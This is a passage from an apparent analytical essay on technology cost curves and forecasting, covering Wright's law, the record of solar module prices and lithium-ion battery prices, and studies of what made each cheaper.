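Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only the five latest changes. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. To account for this, they assumed that good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, and set the strength of this effect to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors. Because they chose the value to fit the errors, the match is less impressive than it looks, especially as the individual series suggest a weaker effect of about 0.25. However, the same value fitted all 20 forecasting periods.

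Over the longest forecast periods, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. This would be relevant to whether progress is slowing, but the bias is not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and there are far fewer data beyond that.

They then applied the method to solar modules, using data to 2013. The price had fallen by about 10% a year with yearly noise of 15%, so over 17 years the median forecast is e^(−1.7), or 18%, of the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt, which is about $0.15 in 2030. The standard deviation of the forecast is a factor of 2.8 in either direction, giving a range from $0.05 to $0.42. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Even with a trend this strong, the future price is very uncertain, though the forecast that it will fall is fairly safe.

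### Curves against experts

The usual alternative to forecasting from a cost curve is to ask experts. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They collected cost forecasts that experts had made in earlier years for six energy technologies, made their own from the same starting years with four models based on Wright's or Moore's law, and checked both sets against costs in 2019.

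The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. For five of the six technologies, the models' median forecasts were also closer. However, both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the team works. The team warns against concluding that models generally beat experts. Six energy technologies over at most ten years is a small sample, and the same policies and markets affected all of them.

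Experts may be more useful for judging a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that asks them to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much builders must customise it for each site. Researchers then convert the ratings into likely learning rates, using technologies with a known record. In tests on wind, solar cells and solar thermal plants, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The method could help most with new technologies, which have no cost curve to extend.

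### Clean energy forecasts and their record

The models that inform international climate policy did much worse than either approach. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and every projection was below 6% a year. The actual fall was 15% a year, or 80% over the decade.

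Many of these models used Wright's law, so the law was not to blame for their errors. But the modellers also limited how fast solar power could spread and set a minimum for its cost. Actual costs have since fallen below many of those minimums. *The future arrived early*, a 2025 pv magazine article by researchers who reviewed 150 newer scenarios, similarly argues that learning rates for solar and batteries have been fairly stable but forecasters assume too few doublings of production. Most of the studies they reviewed put the cost of large solar plants at $160 to $630 per kilowatt in 2050. The global average is already about $500, so the top of that range is too high, but reaching the bottom would still require a fall of two-thirds.

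Way and colleagues instead use Wright's law with no floor on costs and with random shocks like those in Farmer and Lafond's model. They tested it on past data for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% range, but the electrolyser forecasts were less accurate. These tests are easier than real forecasting because the researchers used the production that actually followed. Someone forecasting in 2010 would have had to guess that production, and the climate models guessed it wrong.

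Their forecasts for 2050 depend on how fast the world builds clean energy. If it replaces fossil fuels by about mid-century, they forecast with 95% confidence that solar electricity would cost between $2 and $40 per megawatt-hour. They estimate about an 80% chance that this path would cost less overall than staying with fossil fuels.

The forecasts are only four years old, and no one seems to have scored them formally, so recent costs offer only a rough check. These are usually levelised costs, which divide a plant's lifetime cost by the electricity it produces. According to pv magazine's *Solar LCOE to fall 30% by 2035, says BloombergNEF* (2026), the energy research company BloombergNEF found that the levelised cost of a typical solar farm rose 6% in 2025, to $39 per megawatt-hour. BloombergNEF blamed supply problems, less sunny sites and market reforms in China. The cost of storing electricity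 in batteries fell 27% that year, to $78 per megawatt-hour, well below the $93 BloombergNEF had forecast, according to PV Tech.

One bad year for solar is not very surprising under a random walk. If levelised costs are as noisy as module prices, a 6% rise when the trend predicts a 10% fall is a miss of about one standard deviation. BloombergNEF's longer forecast, a 30% fall by 2035, matters more. That is about 3.5% a year, roughly a third of the historical rate. With a learning rate of 20%, costs would fall that fast if cumulative production grew by about 12% a year. BloombergNEF also expects 2026 to be the first year in which the industry builds less new solar than the year before. Solar power may therefore be moving down the first table, and its cost could fall much more slowly from now on even if the learning rate stays the same.

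### Learning rates that change

These forecasts assume that the learning rate stays the same, but sometimes it changes. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind had a learning rate of 35 to 46% over a recent five-year period, two to four times its long-term rate. Most experts whom the lab's researchers surveyed in 2015 did not anticipate this.

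*From Sputnik to Starship* fits an experience curve to the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit. The fit is very close, but progress sped up around 2010. The study's central forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, with cumulative payload growing 13.3% a year. Those figures imply a learning rate of about 60%, three times Wright's figure for aeroplanes. The forecast depends heavily on the steep recent slope continuing.

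Analysts also have to decide whose production to count. Suppose the world has made 100 electrolysers, 10 of them in Europe, and European factories make 10 more. If every maker learns from every other, the relevant cumulative production has grown by 10%, and a 20% learning rate lowers the cost by 3%. If European makers learn only from their own work, their production has doubled and their cost falls by 20%. *The structure of technological learning* found that choices like this can change forecasts for electrolysers substantially, even with the same learning rate. It recommends trying several structures, which seems right, but that also means a single curve for a young technology deserves little trust.

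### Price, cost and quality

Many cost curves plot prices, because companies rarely publish their costs. Shortages and changes in profit margins therefore distort these curves, as they do the figures for AI chips and computer memory. Nagy's collection includes both costs and prices. Farmer and Lafond used mostly costs and a few prices, and think that mixing the two adds noise to their tests without changing the main result.

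Like the productivity statistics, cost curves can also miss improvements in quality. A curve of the cost per television set misses most of the improvement in televisions. Better quality can even make a technology look worse, as when cleaner power stations cost more to build and raise the price of electricity. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of Indian firms in which research-intensive industries had rising unit costs, perhaps because their research went into better products instead of cheaper ones. Cost per unit is most reliable for things like electricity or computer memory, where one unit is a close substitute for another.

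### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Researchers can only draw a curve for a product that somebody kept making and measuring. Nagy's team required at least ten years of cost and production data with no gaps, so a product that failed after three years was excluded. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. They did this because they wanted to forecast improving technologies, but a real forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will improve.

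That leaves 53 improving technologies out of 66, or 80%. But Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better drilling and mining have only offset the depletion of the easiest deposits. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. If this is right, the databases contain far too many technologies whose costs fell, and their average learning rate is a poor guess for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond report that leaving out various technologies made little difference to their results, but that test cannot cover products that were never in the database.

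Nuclear power is the clearest case of rising costs. It came into use at about the same time as solar cells, with the first commercial plant in 1956 and the first solar-powered satellite in 1958. Solar modules then became thousands of times cheaper. According to Farmer and Lafond, the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied widely but doubled or tripled overall.

Their table also shows the logarithm of nuclear electricity's cost rising by an average of 0.13 a year over 20 years of data, which would multiply the cost by about twelve. The method calculates the trend from only the first and last years, so one cheap early plant or one expensive late one could produce such a figure, which makes the smaller estimate more believable.

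Wright's law can describe this rise in reactor costs only with a negative learning rate. In an invented example where the cost tripled while cumulative production grew tenfold, *b* would be −0.48 and each doubling of cumulative production would raise the cost by 39%. Nuclear output grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar output has in recent decades, so slow growth does not explain the rise. Experience building reactors either did not lower their cost or lowered it by less than other factors raised it.

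Tighter safety requirements were one of those things. A later reactor was in part a different and safer product, so some of the increase in cost paid for better quality, though the curve shows it as a loss. Reactors are also large, complex and partly designed for each site, so builders have few chances to repeat exactly the same job. That fits the evidence from the expert ratings. The models that Meng and her colleagues used also forecast lower costs in 2030 for modular technologies than for less modular ones.

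Farmer and Lafond cite work by Mark Cooper showing that, for several decades, official and expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. A forecaster who applied the 20% learning rate of aeroplanes would also have underestimated costs, but one who extended nuclear power's own record would have forecast rising costs once there were enough plants to show a trend.

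Way and colleagues estimate that replacing fossil fuels mainly with nuclear power would cost about $25 trillion more than keeping them, at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and without counting climate damage. The estimate assumes that nuclear costs will stay flat or rise, as they have in the past. Several companies plan to build small reactors in factories. If that works, past costs would be a poor guide, but nobody has yet built enough of these reactors to draw a cost curve.

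## Solar modules

A solar module is a flat panel of several dozen silicon cells wired together, which builders fix to a roof or to a frame in a field. Sellers quote its price per watt of power it delivers in full standard sunlight. Solar is the usual example of a cost curve because factories make hundreds of millions of nearly identical modules a year and researchers have price records going back half a century.

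### Fifty years of prices

Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) joins three sources into one series. The figures for 1975 to 2003 come from the policy researcher Gregory Nemet, and those for 2004 to 2009 from Farmer and Lafond. Later figures come from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which uses a benchmark for modules on sale in Europe. The site adjusts for inflation with the US GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the American economy produces. If general prices have quadrupled since a given year, a module that cost $25 in that year is recorded as $100.

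The updated series ends in 2024. An older version, Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*, gives a price of $106 a watt for 1976 and $0.38 for 2019, both in 2019 dollars. At the end of July 2026 the main type of Chinese export module cost $0.109 a watt before shipping, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026), a note from the price-reporting company OPIS.

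The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 280 between 1976 and 2019, or 12% a year. Over the same period, the world's installed solar capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000, which is almost 21 doublings. Calculated from those two years alone, the learning rate (the percentage fall in price with each doubling of capacity) is 24%. Estimates that use all the years are usually about 20%.

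The fall in module prices paused from 2005 to 2008, when the solar industry outgrew its supply of purified silicon (polysilicon) and the price of silicon surged. Anyone who judged the technology by those years alone would have thought that its progress was over.

### Modules, systems and electricity

A module is only one part of a solar farm, and the cost of the farm is only one influence on the cost of its electricity. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, IRENA's latest annual cost report, give world averages for large solar farms in 2025 dollars:

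| | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed cost, $ per kilowatt | 5,399 | 954 | 708 | 667 |
| Levelised cost of electricity, $ per megawatt-hour | 408 | 50 | 43 | 44 |

Module prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, but installed cost fell by only 26% and the cost of electricity by 14%. If the module price drops from 30 cents a watt to 10 (round figures for illustration), a developer saves $200 per kilowatt but still has to pay for frames, cables, labour, permits and a grid connection. In the countries IRENA examined, modules and inverters (which convert a module's direct current into the grid's alternating current) made up 35% of installed cost on average in 2025, so about two-thirds of the cost would remain even if both were free.

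In 2025 installed cost fell by another 6%, but electricity from new farms did not get cheaper. Dardour and colleagues mainly blame higher financing costs in China, where the government had replaced guaranteed tariffs with market prices. Financing matters a great deal for solar because farms need no fuel, so owners pay nearly everything at the start. The new farms also produced only 16.5% of what they would generate running at full power all year, compared with 17.4% for those built in 2024. That alone cancels almost the whole saving, since 94% of the cost divided by 95% of the output is about 99% of the previous cost per unit of electricity. Neither the higher financing costs nor the lower output is evidence that solar technology has stopped improving.

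IRENA estimates a learning rate of 34% for installed systems, well above the usual figure for modules. Its regional rates range from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe, with China at 22%. As with electrolysers, the rate depends on whose production the model includes. Production in China was largely responsible for lowering the price of the modules that European developers bought, but the model included only Europe's own installations.

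### What made modules cheaper

A learning rate describes the fall in cost without explaining it. To find the causes, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, started from an equation for what a module costs to make. In words, the equation for one wafer (the thin slice of silicon that becomes a cell) is roughly:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (wafer area × efficiency × yield × strength of sunlight)

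Efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy that the module turns into electricity, and yield is the share of products without faults. Factory costs consist of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. In the model, doubling the size of a factory cuts these costs per module by about 17%.

They then filled in the equation for three years:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, 2015 dollars per watt | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 |
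| Efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Wafer area, square centimetres | 90 | 156 | 243 |
| Wafer thickness, thousandths of a millimetre | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of silicon that ends up in wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Silicon price, 2015 dollars per kilogram | 126 | 36 | 26 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical factory output, megawatts a year | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

The last step divides the fall in cost among these changes. This is difficult because the variables multiply one another, so the saving from thinner wafers depends on how much silicon cost at the time. Kavlak and her co-authors take the logarithm of each variable's change and multiply it by an average of the costs that the variable affects. They choose the average so that the contributions add up exactly to the total fall in cost.

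Efficiency, for example, affects every part of the cost, which works out at an average of about $12.30 a watt for 1980–2001. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13%, and ln(13 ÷ 8) is 0.49. Its contribution is therefore 12.30 × 0.49, or about $6 of the $25 fall (24%).

From 1980 to 2012, higher efficiency accounts for 23% of the fall, cheaper materials other than silicon for 21%, and cheaper silicon for 16%. Using less silicon accounts for 14%, larger wafers and larger factories for 11% each, and better yield for 7%. A leftover term for factory costs offsets 4%.

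Kavlak and colleagues also grouped these changes by the kind of activity behind them. They credited efficiency, wafer area and silicon use to research, yield to learning by doing, and factory size to economies of scale. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. Cheaper silicon counts as scale after 2001, but before then as "other", because solar firms were mostly using wafers that chip makers had rejected. These rules give the following shares of the fall in cost:

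| | 1980–2001 | 2001–12 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The paper's abstract describes scale as approaching research in importance after 2001, but by these calculations scale was slightly ahead. The last column closely resembles the first because $25 of the $28 fall in cost came before 2001. In percentage terms, cost fell faster after 2001, by 11% a year compared with 9% before. Weighting each period by its percentage fall instead of its dollar fall lowers research's share to about 54% and raises scale's to about 30%.

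Learning by doing, in which workers and managers get better at a routine through repetition, accounts for only 7% of the fall, or somewhat more if it also helped to improve wafers. People often use it to explain Wright's law, but production could also have driven the decline in other ways. A growing market pays for bigger factories and gives companies a reason to do research. Kavlak and her co-authors estimate that policies to expand the market, such as subsidised tariffs, caused about 60% of the fall if half of the research was private. If private research contributed nothing, the share would still be about a third.

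All these shares depend on the equation used to calculate them. Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the cost decline to larger factories, whereas Kavlak and her co-authors attributed 8% to them over about the same period. Nemet assumed that every cost shrinks as factories grow, while Kavlak's team assumed this only for costs other than materials. The finding that many different improvements contributed seems more reliable than any single percentage.

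### New science or better manufacturing

In this study, research includes any change that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, such as better wire saws for slicing silicon, so the category is much broader than new science. Of the variables, efficiency is the closest to science, and much of its improvement came from work on how cells absorb light and how they lose energy at their surfaces. So roughly a quarter of the cost decline to 2012 came from better cells, and a bit over a third from engineering research on wafers and materials. Most of the rest came from bigger factories, fewer faults and cheaper silicon.

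The proportions since 2012 look similar. The dominant design, TOPCon, puts a very thin oxide layer under the metal contacts to reduce losses, and new modules of this type have an efficiency of about 24.4%. The rise from 15.2% would cut the cost per watt by 38% if nothing else changed. The export price of July 2026 is about 90% below the 2012 cost, even before adjusting for inflation, so everything else together must have cut the remainder by 84%. Some of that was probably lost profit, as the next part explains.

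In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), Martin Green, an Australian engineer whose laboratory developed several leading cell designs, argues that this kind of accounting overlooks a "butterfly effect" of chance meetings between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. This is a fair point about history. It doesn't change the shares, but it is a reason not to treat them as independent. Nobody would have built thousand-megawatt factories for a cell that did not work, so it would be wrong to conclude that three-quarters of the decline would have happened without better cells.

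Science may matter more in the next stage. A single silicon cell can convert at most about 29% of sunlight, which leaves limited room to improve on today's modules. Cells with an added layer of perovskite, a different light-absorbing crystal, can exceed that limit, and small laboratory versions have reached 34.85%. Manufacturers hope to sell such cells widely within two years but still have to show that perovskite lasts outdoors.

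### When price stops tracking cost

China has more than 90% of the world's solar manufacturing capacity, and its companies built far more capacity than buyers needed. Dardour and colleagues write that Chinese firms sold modules at prices "often close to, or even below, manufacturing cost". Much of the recent fall in price was therefore a transfer from the makers' shareholders and lenders to their customers.

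World solar capacity quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, to 2,393 gigawatts. As a rough estimate, an experience curve with a learning rate of 20% implies that those two doublings should have cut the 2019 price of $0.38 to about $0.24. The export price in July 2026 was less than half the estimated price, though part of the gap arises because the 2019 figure is a European price.

IRENA's *Solar PV Supply Chain Cost Tool* (Ayres and Gilmanova, 2026) also models what modules should cost, adding up electricity, labour, materials and equipment at each stage from polysilicon to the finished module. PV Tech reports a result of $0.18 a watt for a module made entirely in Vietnam, the same as for a Chinese one. The July price is 39% lower, a gap as large as the saving from two doublings of production. The true loss per module is probably smaller, because the modelled figure includes a normal profit. Ayres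 and Gilmanova also advise treating their results as directional. But pv magazine reports that IRENA considers Chinese import prices well below what the industry needs to sustain itself.

Low prices may also have reduced quality, and price per watt does not account for modules that fail early. Dardour and colleagues cite factory inspections by the testing company Kiwa, which found more serious defects in newer manufacturing centres than in established ones.

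In 2025 modules in Europe were cheaper than ever, with high-efficiency types down 24% to $0.15 a watt. The Chinese government tried to stop the price war, and manufacturers cut output. In the first quarter of 2026 European prices rose by 5 to 14%, depending on the type. One reason was the cost of silver, which forms the fine lines that collect current from a cell. The price of cells rose from an average of 4.3 cents a watt in 2025 to 5.8 cents by the end of that quarter. In April China abolished the 9% refund of value-added tax on exported modules, which raised prices abroad without changing production costs.

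The rise did not last. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026), weak demand pushed prices down in July, and when manufacturers raised their asking prices in August, buyers mostly refused to pay more. At the end of September, Chinese export prices were above their August low but below their early July level. They held steady in mid-October, although polysilicon producers were trying to set minimum prices (*China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism*, 2026). European prices rose that month after falling for two months (Touriño Jacobo, *European solar module and inverter prices rose in October*, 2026). By 20 November, Chinese export prices were slipping again because manufacturers were clearing less efficient stock before a stricter standard took effect (*China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency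 stock*, 2026). They are probably still near 11 cents.

These movements are poor evidence of either faster or slower technological progress. If Chinese manufacturers return to normal profits, prices could stay flat for years while costs keep falling. Silver, by contrast, is a real cost. It does not get cheaper as factories gain experience, so manufacturers can only use less of it. TaiyangNews reports that IRENA expects silver use to fall by 25% between 2025 and 2030.

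### The forecasting record

The best-known official energy forecasts come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the IEA expected 244 by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, according to a 2024 essay in The Economist. Even Greenpeace's forecast of 921 gigawatts by 2030, which looked wild at the time, was far too low. Through most of the 2010s the IEA's main scenario showed yearly installations staying roughly level, but the industry installed more each year. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, made this famous with a chart comparing the agency's flat projections with the steep rise in actual installations.

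Underestimating deployment also meant overestimating cost, as in the projections that Way and colleagues collected. Going from 23 to 244 gigawatts is 3.4 doublings, which at a learning rate of 20% cuts cost by 53%. The actual growth to 2025 was 6.7 doublings, which cuts it by 78%. The IEA's figure therefore implies costs about twice as high as the actual growth does, and higher solar costs in a model reduce the deployment it projects.

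The IEA also overestimated financing costs. In its 2020 *World Energy Outlook*, it lowered its estimates of the cost of solar electricity by 20 to 50%, mainly because it began using the low interest rates that developers with government-backed contracts were paying.

The agency usually defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. Its main scenario shows what would happen if governments did only what they had already announced, and governments kept announcing more. This is a reasonable defence of any single edition, since few people in 2009 foresaw how much China would spend on solar, but it is less convincing for a decade of errors in the same direction. A model in which solar keeps getting cheaper but sales never rise has a fault that new policies do not explain. Many readers also treated the main scenario as a forecast.

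Forecasters still sometimes underestimate solar growth. Some expected installations to drop in 2025 because of the policy changes in China, but installations rose by 4% to a record 511 gigawatts.

To avoid the old mistake, IRENA's own outlook assumes that cheaper systems attract more buyers, whose purchases make systems cheaper still. The modellers then adjust the results for labour, permits and other local costs, and treat China's costs as a floor for everyone else's. In the resulting projection, installed cost falls by 39% by 2030 but by only 14% over the next five years. That is about 9% and then 3% a year, compared with 13% a year since 2010. The slowdown is plausible for frames, labour and permits, which now make up most of the cost. But it depends partly on the modellers' judgement about how low costs can go, and such judgements have a bad record for solar.

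## Lithium-ion batteries

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode, through a liquid electrolyte. Sony sold the first ones in 1991. Prices are usually given per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity, and by that measure cells have become cheaper about as fast as solar modules. Unlike solar manufacturers, who still mostly use silicon cells, battery makers have repeatedly changed the material in the cathode, usually the most expensive part of the cell.

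### Rebuilding the price record

By 2020 researchers had published estimates of the yearly fall in cell prices that ranged from 8.8% to 29%, and learning rates from 14% to 30%. Extending the price data behind those estimates put the year when cells would reach $75 per kilowatt-hour anywhere between 2009 and 2027. Some of the disagreement came from the raw numbers, which Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, set out to clean up. (Trancik also worked on the solar study that split the fall in module costs into its causes.)

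The researchers found 25 series of cell prices and traced each to its original source as far as they could, to avoid counting the same numbers twice. Some series that gave no cell shape were near copies of older ones for cylindrical cells. The researchers converted all prices to 2018 dollars and kept cells separate from finished packs. They then built one series for cylindrical cells and another for all shapes, averaging wherever several reliable series covered the same years. They used prices reported for only a single year just as a check, since some came from academics who had bought a few cells at a high markup.

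The price of a cell has fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by 13% a year on average, with a learning rate of 20% for all shapes and 24% for cylindrical cells. Learning rates calculated for every stretch of seven or more years between 1991 and 2016 covered nearly the whole range that other researchers had published. Much of the earlier disagreement could therefore have come from the choice of years. The learning rate showed no clear trend towards the end of the period.

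The main weakness is that some of the series come from consultants who don't always explain their methods and may have borrowed from one another, so the 25 series are probably not all independent.

### Energy per litre

The best cells on sale held about 200 watt-hours per litre in 1991 and over 700 in 2018. Energy per kilogram rose from about 80 watt-hours to over 250. A price per kilowatt-hour ignores both gains, although nobody would want a phone with a battery three and a half times as large. Ziegler and Trancik therefore also calculated

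price per unit of service = price per kilowatt-hour ÷ energy per litre

This measure divides price by energy per litre, so it falls by three-quarters if the price halves and the energy per litre doubles. Energy per litre grew by nearly 5% a year, so the measure fell by 17% a year, compared with 13% for price alone. The learning rate rises from 20% to 27%, and from 24% to 31% for cylindrical cells. Using energy per kilogram instead gives slightly smaller increases.

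The formula gives a doubling of energy per litre the same weight as a halving of the price. Ziegler and Trancik chose these weights because they had no survey of what buyers would pay. The weights may be about right for a phone, but they are surely wrong for a shipping container of batteries beside a wind farm, where space is cheap. They also had to combine average prices with the energy density of the best cells, because nobody had recorded how many of each type were sold. If ordinary cells improved more slowly than the best ones, 17% is too high. On the other hand, the measure leaves out how many times a cell can be charged before it wears out. This matters a great deal for grid storage, but old records of it are poor.

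They also inferred from the gap between 13% and 17% that the price might have fallen faster if makers had put less effort into small, light cells. Batteries designed for the grid might therefore get cheaper more quickly than those for phones and cars.

### Cells, packs and grid storage

Ziegler and Trancik's record is for cells, while the figures in most news reports are for packs, which add a casing, wiring and electronics. The pack figures come from an annual survey by BloombergNEF. Its series starts at $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and reaches $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, the company's head of clean transport.

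The 2025 price was a record low, 8% below the year before. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the fall to overcapacity in China, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper chemistry. The price of packs for grid storage fell by 45% to $70, making them the cheapest kind for the first time, as Ziegler and Trancik's argument would suggest, though a glut of cells is a simpler explanation for so large a fall in one year. BloombergNEF expected pack prices to fall another 3% in 2026, to $105 (EVXL, *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts*, 2025).

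Prices rose instead. The average pack cost $117 in 2026, up 5%, as Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports from the survey released on 1 December. The 5% is measured from $111, which is the 2025 price in 2026 dollars. Comparing the two published headlines, $108 and $117, would overstate the rise at 8%. These are the 2026 prices, most of them from the same survey, as given in Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026):

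| Product | $ per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Cell with a lithium iron phosphate cathode | 58 |
| Average cell for electric cars | 78 |
| Pack for electric cars | 104 |
| Rack for grid storage | 89 |
| Average of all packs | 117 |
| Tesla Megapack 3, a complete storage unit, before installation | about 278 |

The average price is higher than the price for either cars or storage, partly because it includes buses and commercial vehicles, whose packs cost $207 outside China. Cells make up three-quarters of the price of a car pack but a much smaller share of the price of a Megapack, which also contains an inverter, cooling and software. A large fall in cell prices can therefore leave most of the price of the finished system unchanged, just as a fall in module prices can for a solar farm.

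Prices for car packs rose by only 2%, while prices for storage racks rose by 23% because Chinese demand for storage exceeded the supply of cells. Policy accounted for much of the rest of the increase. North American prices rose 16% to $145, which Kothari attributes to tariffs and more local production, while European prices fell 4%. China reduced its tax rebate on exported batteries and introduced a consumption tax on them. Storage racks still became about a third cheaper over two years, so neither the 45% fall nor the 23% rise is good evidence of how much the technology changed.

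### Lithium prices and the rise of 2022

The only other yearly rise in the survey came in 2022, when the average pack price went up 7% to $151. Lithium carbonate, the form in which cell makers usually buy lithium, reached nearly 600,000 yuan a tonne in China that November, about ten times its price at the start of 2021. A kilowatt-hour of cells needs roughly 0.6 kilograms of it, which costs about $50 at the peak price and about $7 at 80,000 yuan a tonne.

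Raw materials set a minimum price for any given cell design, because even experienced manufacturers cannot sell cells for less than the cost of the metals in them for long. But this minimum can move by $40 within a year or two, and it rose in 2022 because demand had grown faster than mining. Pack prices rose far less than spot lithium prices, in part because many buyers had long-term contracts. More supply brought lithium back to about 100,000 yuan by the end of 2023, and pack prices that year were already below their 2021 level after inflation. The 2022 rise is therefore poor evidence that battery prices had reached a lasting minimum.

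A rise in material costs has a larger proportional effect on battery prices as other costs fall. A $10 increase would have added less than 1% to the price of a pack in 2010, but would add 9% to the 2025 price. Years of rising battery prices should therefore become more common, even if the technology improves steadily.

Lithium played a smaller part in 2026 and has since become cheaper again. Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese company Envision, said the price of lithium carbonate had dropped from a peak of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, enough to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15% (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). BloombergNEF expects pack prices to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its battery research, told Kothari that steep drops are typical of young industries and that she expects more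 gradual ones now.

Battery prices are already falling more slowly. Pack prices in 2026 were 92% below their 2010 level after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). The yearly changes in the surveys since 2021 (+7%, −14%, −20%, −8% and +5%) compound to a fall of 29% in five years, or about 7% a year, which implies a fall of about 18% a year from 2010 to 2021. The 2026 rise alone does not explain the slowdown, because prices fell only about 9% a year between 2021 and the record low of 2025. The slowdown in the price series is real, though five years that include two price shocks are a short period to judge by.

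### What made cells cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, applied the solar method to batteries. To compare like with like, they kept to a single format, the "18650" cylinder (18 millimetres wide and 65 long), and to cells designed to hold as much energy as possible. The modelled cost fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in the late 1990s to about $210 in the early 2010s:

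| Change | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| More charge stored in a cell of the same size | 38% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% |
| Cheaper materials and parts other than the cathode | 21% |
| Lower factory costs (labour, energy, equipment) | 14% |
| Using more of the charge the cathode can hold | 10% |
| Fewer faults and less waste | 2% |
| Larger areas of metal foil | −3% |

Storing more charge in a cell lowers the cost per kilowatt-hour because the cost of the other parts is spread over more energy. In the late 1990s, a cell held about 5.3 watt-hours, and its can and fittings cost about 56 cents, or $106 per kilowatt-hour. By the early 2010s, a cell of the same size held about 10.9 watt-hours, so a can and fittings at the same price would have added only $51 per kilowatt-hour.

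They then grouped the changes by the activity behind them. Public and private research accounts for about 54% of the decline, economies of scale for nearly 30%, learning by doing for 2%, and other causes for 14%. According to BEST Magazine, the "vast majority" of the research share came from chemistry and materials science, so advances in those fields caused well over a quarter of the whole decline.

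Some of these shares depend on assumptions. Cathode materials got cheaper because of better recipes, bigger orders and changes in metal prices, and Ziegler and colleagues attributed a third of the drop to each. When they tried extreme alternatives, research nearly always remained the largest contributor. The factory share is much less certain, ranging from 1% to 26%. Cells in the late 1990s also sold for an average of $2,140, far more than the modelled cost, though part of that gap arises because most of the cost data come from nearer 2000, when the price was $990.

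The price of Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, while the car itself changed little. The savings came mainly from standard parts, a moving assembly line and enormous volume. Batteries could not have become cheap that way. Materials made up about 75% of the cost of a cell in the late 1990s, so even if the factory had cost nothing to run, the cost would still have been about $610, nearly three times what it was in the early 2010s.

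Solar modules fall between the two. Research also contributed the most there until 2001, after which economies of scale contributed slightly more. Ziegler and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether batteries will follow the same pattern. Their data end in 2015, before most of today's giant battery factories opened, so the share from scale may well have grown since.

### New chemistries

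The breakdown also leaves out the largest recent change, the move to lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes, because it covers only cells with a high energy density. Early cells had cathodes of lithium cobalt oxide. Makers then replaced much of the expensive cobalt with nickel, manganese or aluminium. LFP cathodes contain no cobalt or nickel. In 2025, LFP packs cost an average of $81 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $128 for packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC), according to BloombergNEF.

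A shift toward LFP can lower the average price even if neither type gets cheaper. In a hypothetical market with only these two types, raising LFP's share from 40% to 60% would lower the average from $109 to $100. That 9% fall is about as large as the one in the 2025 survey.

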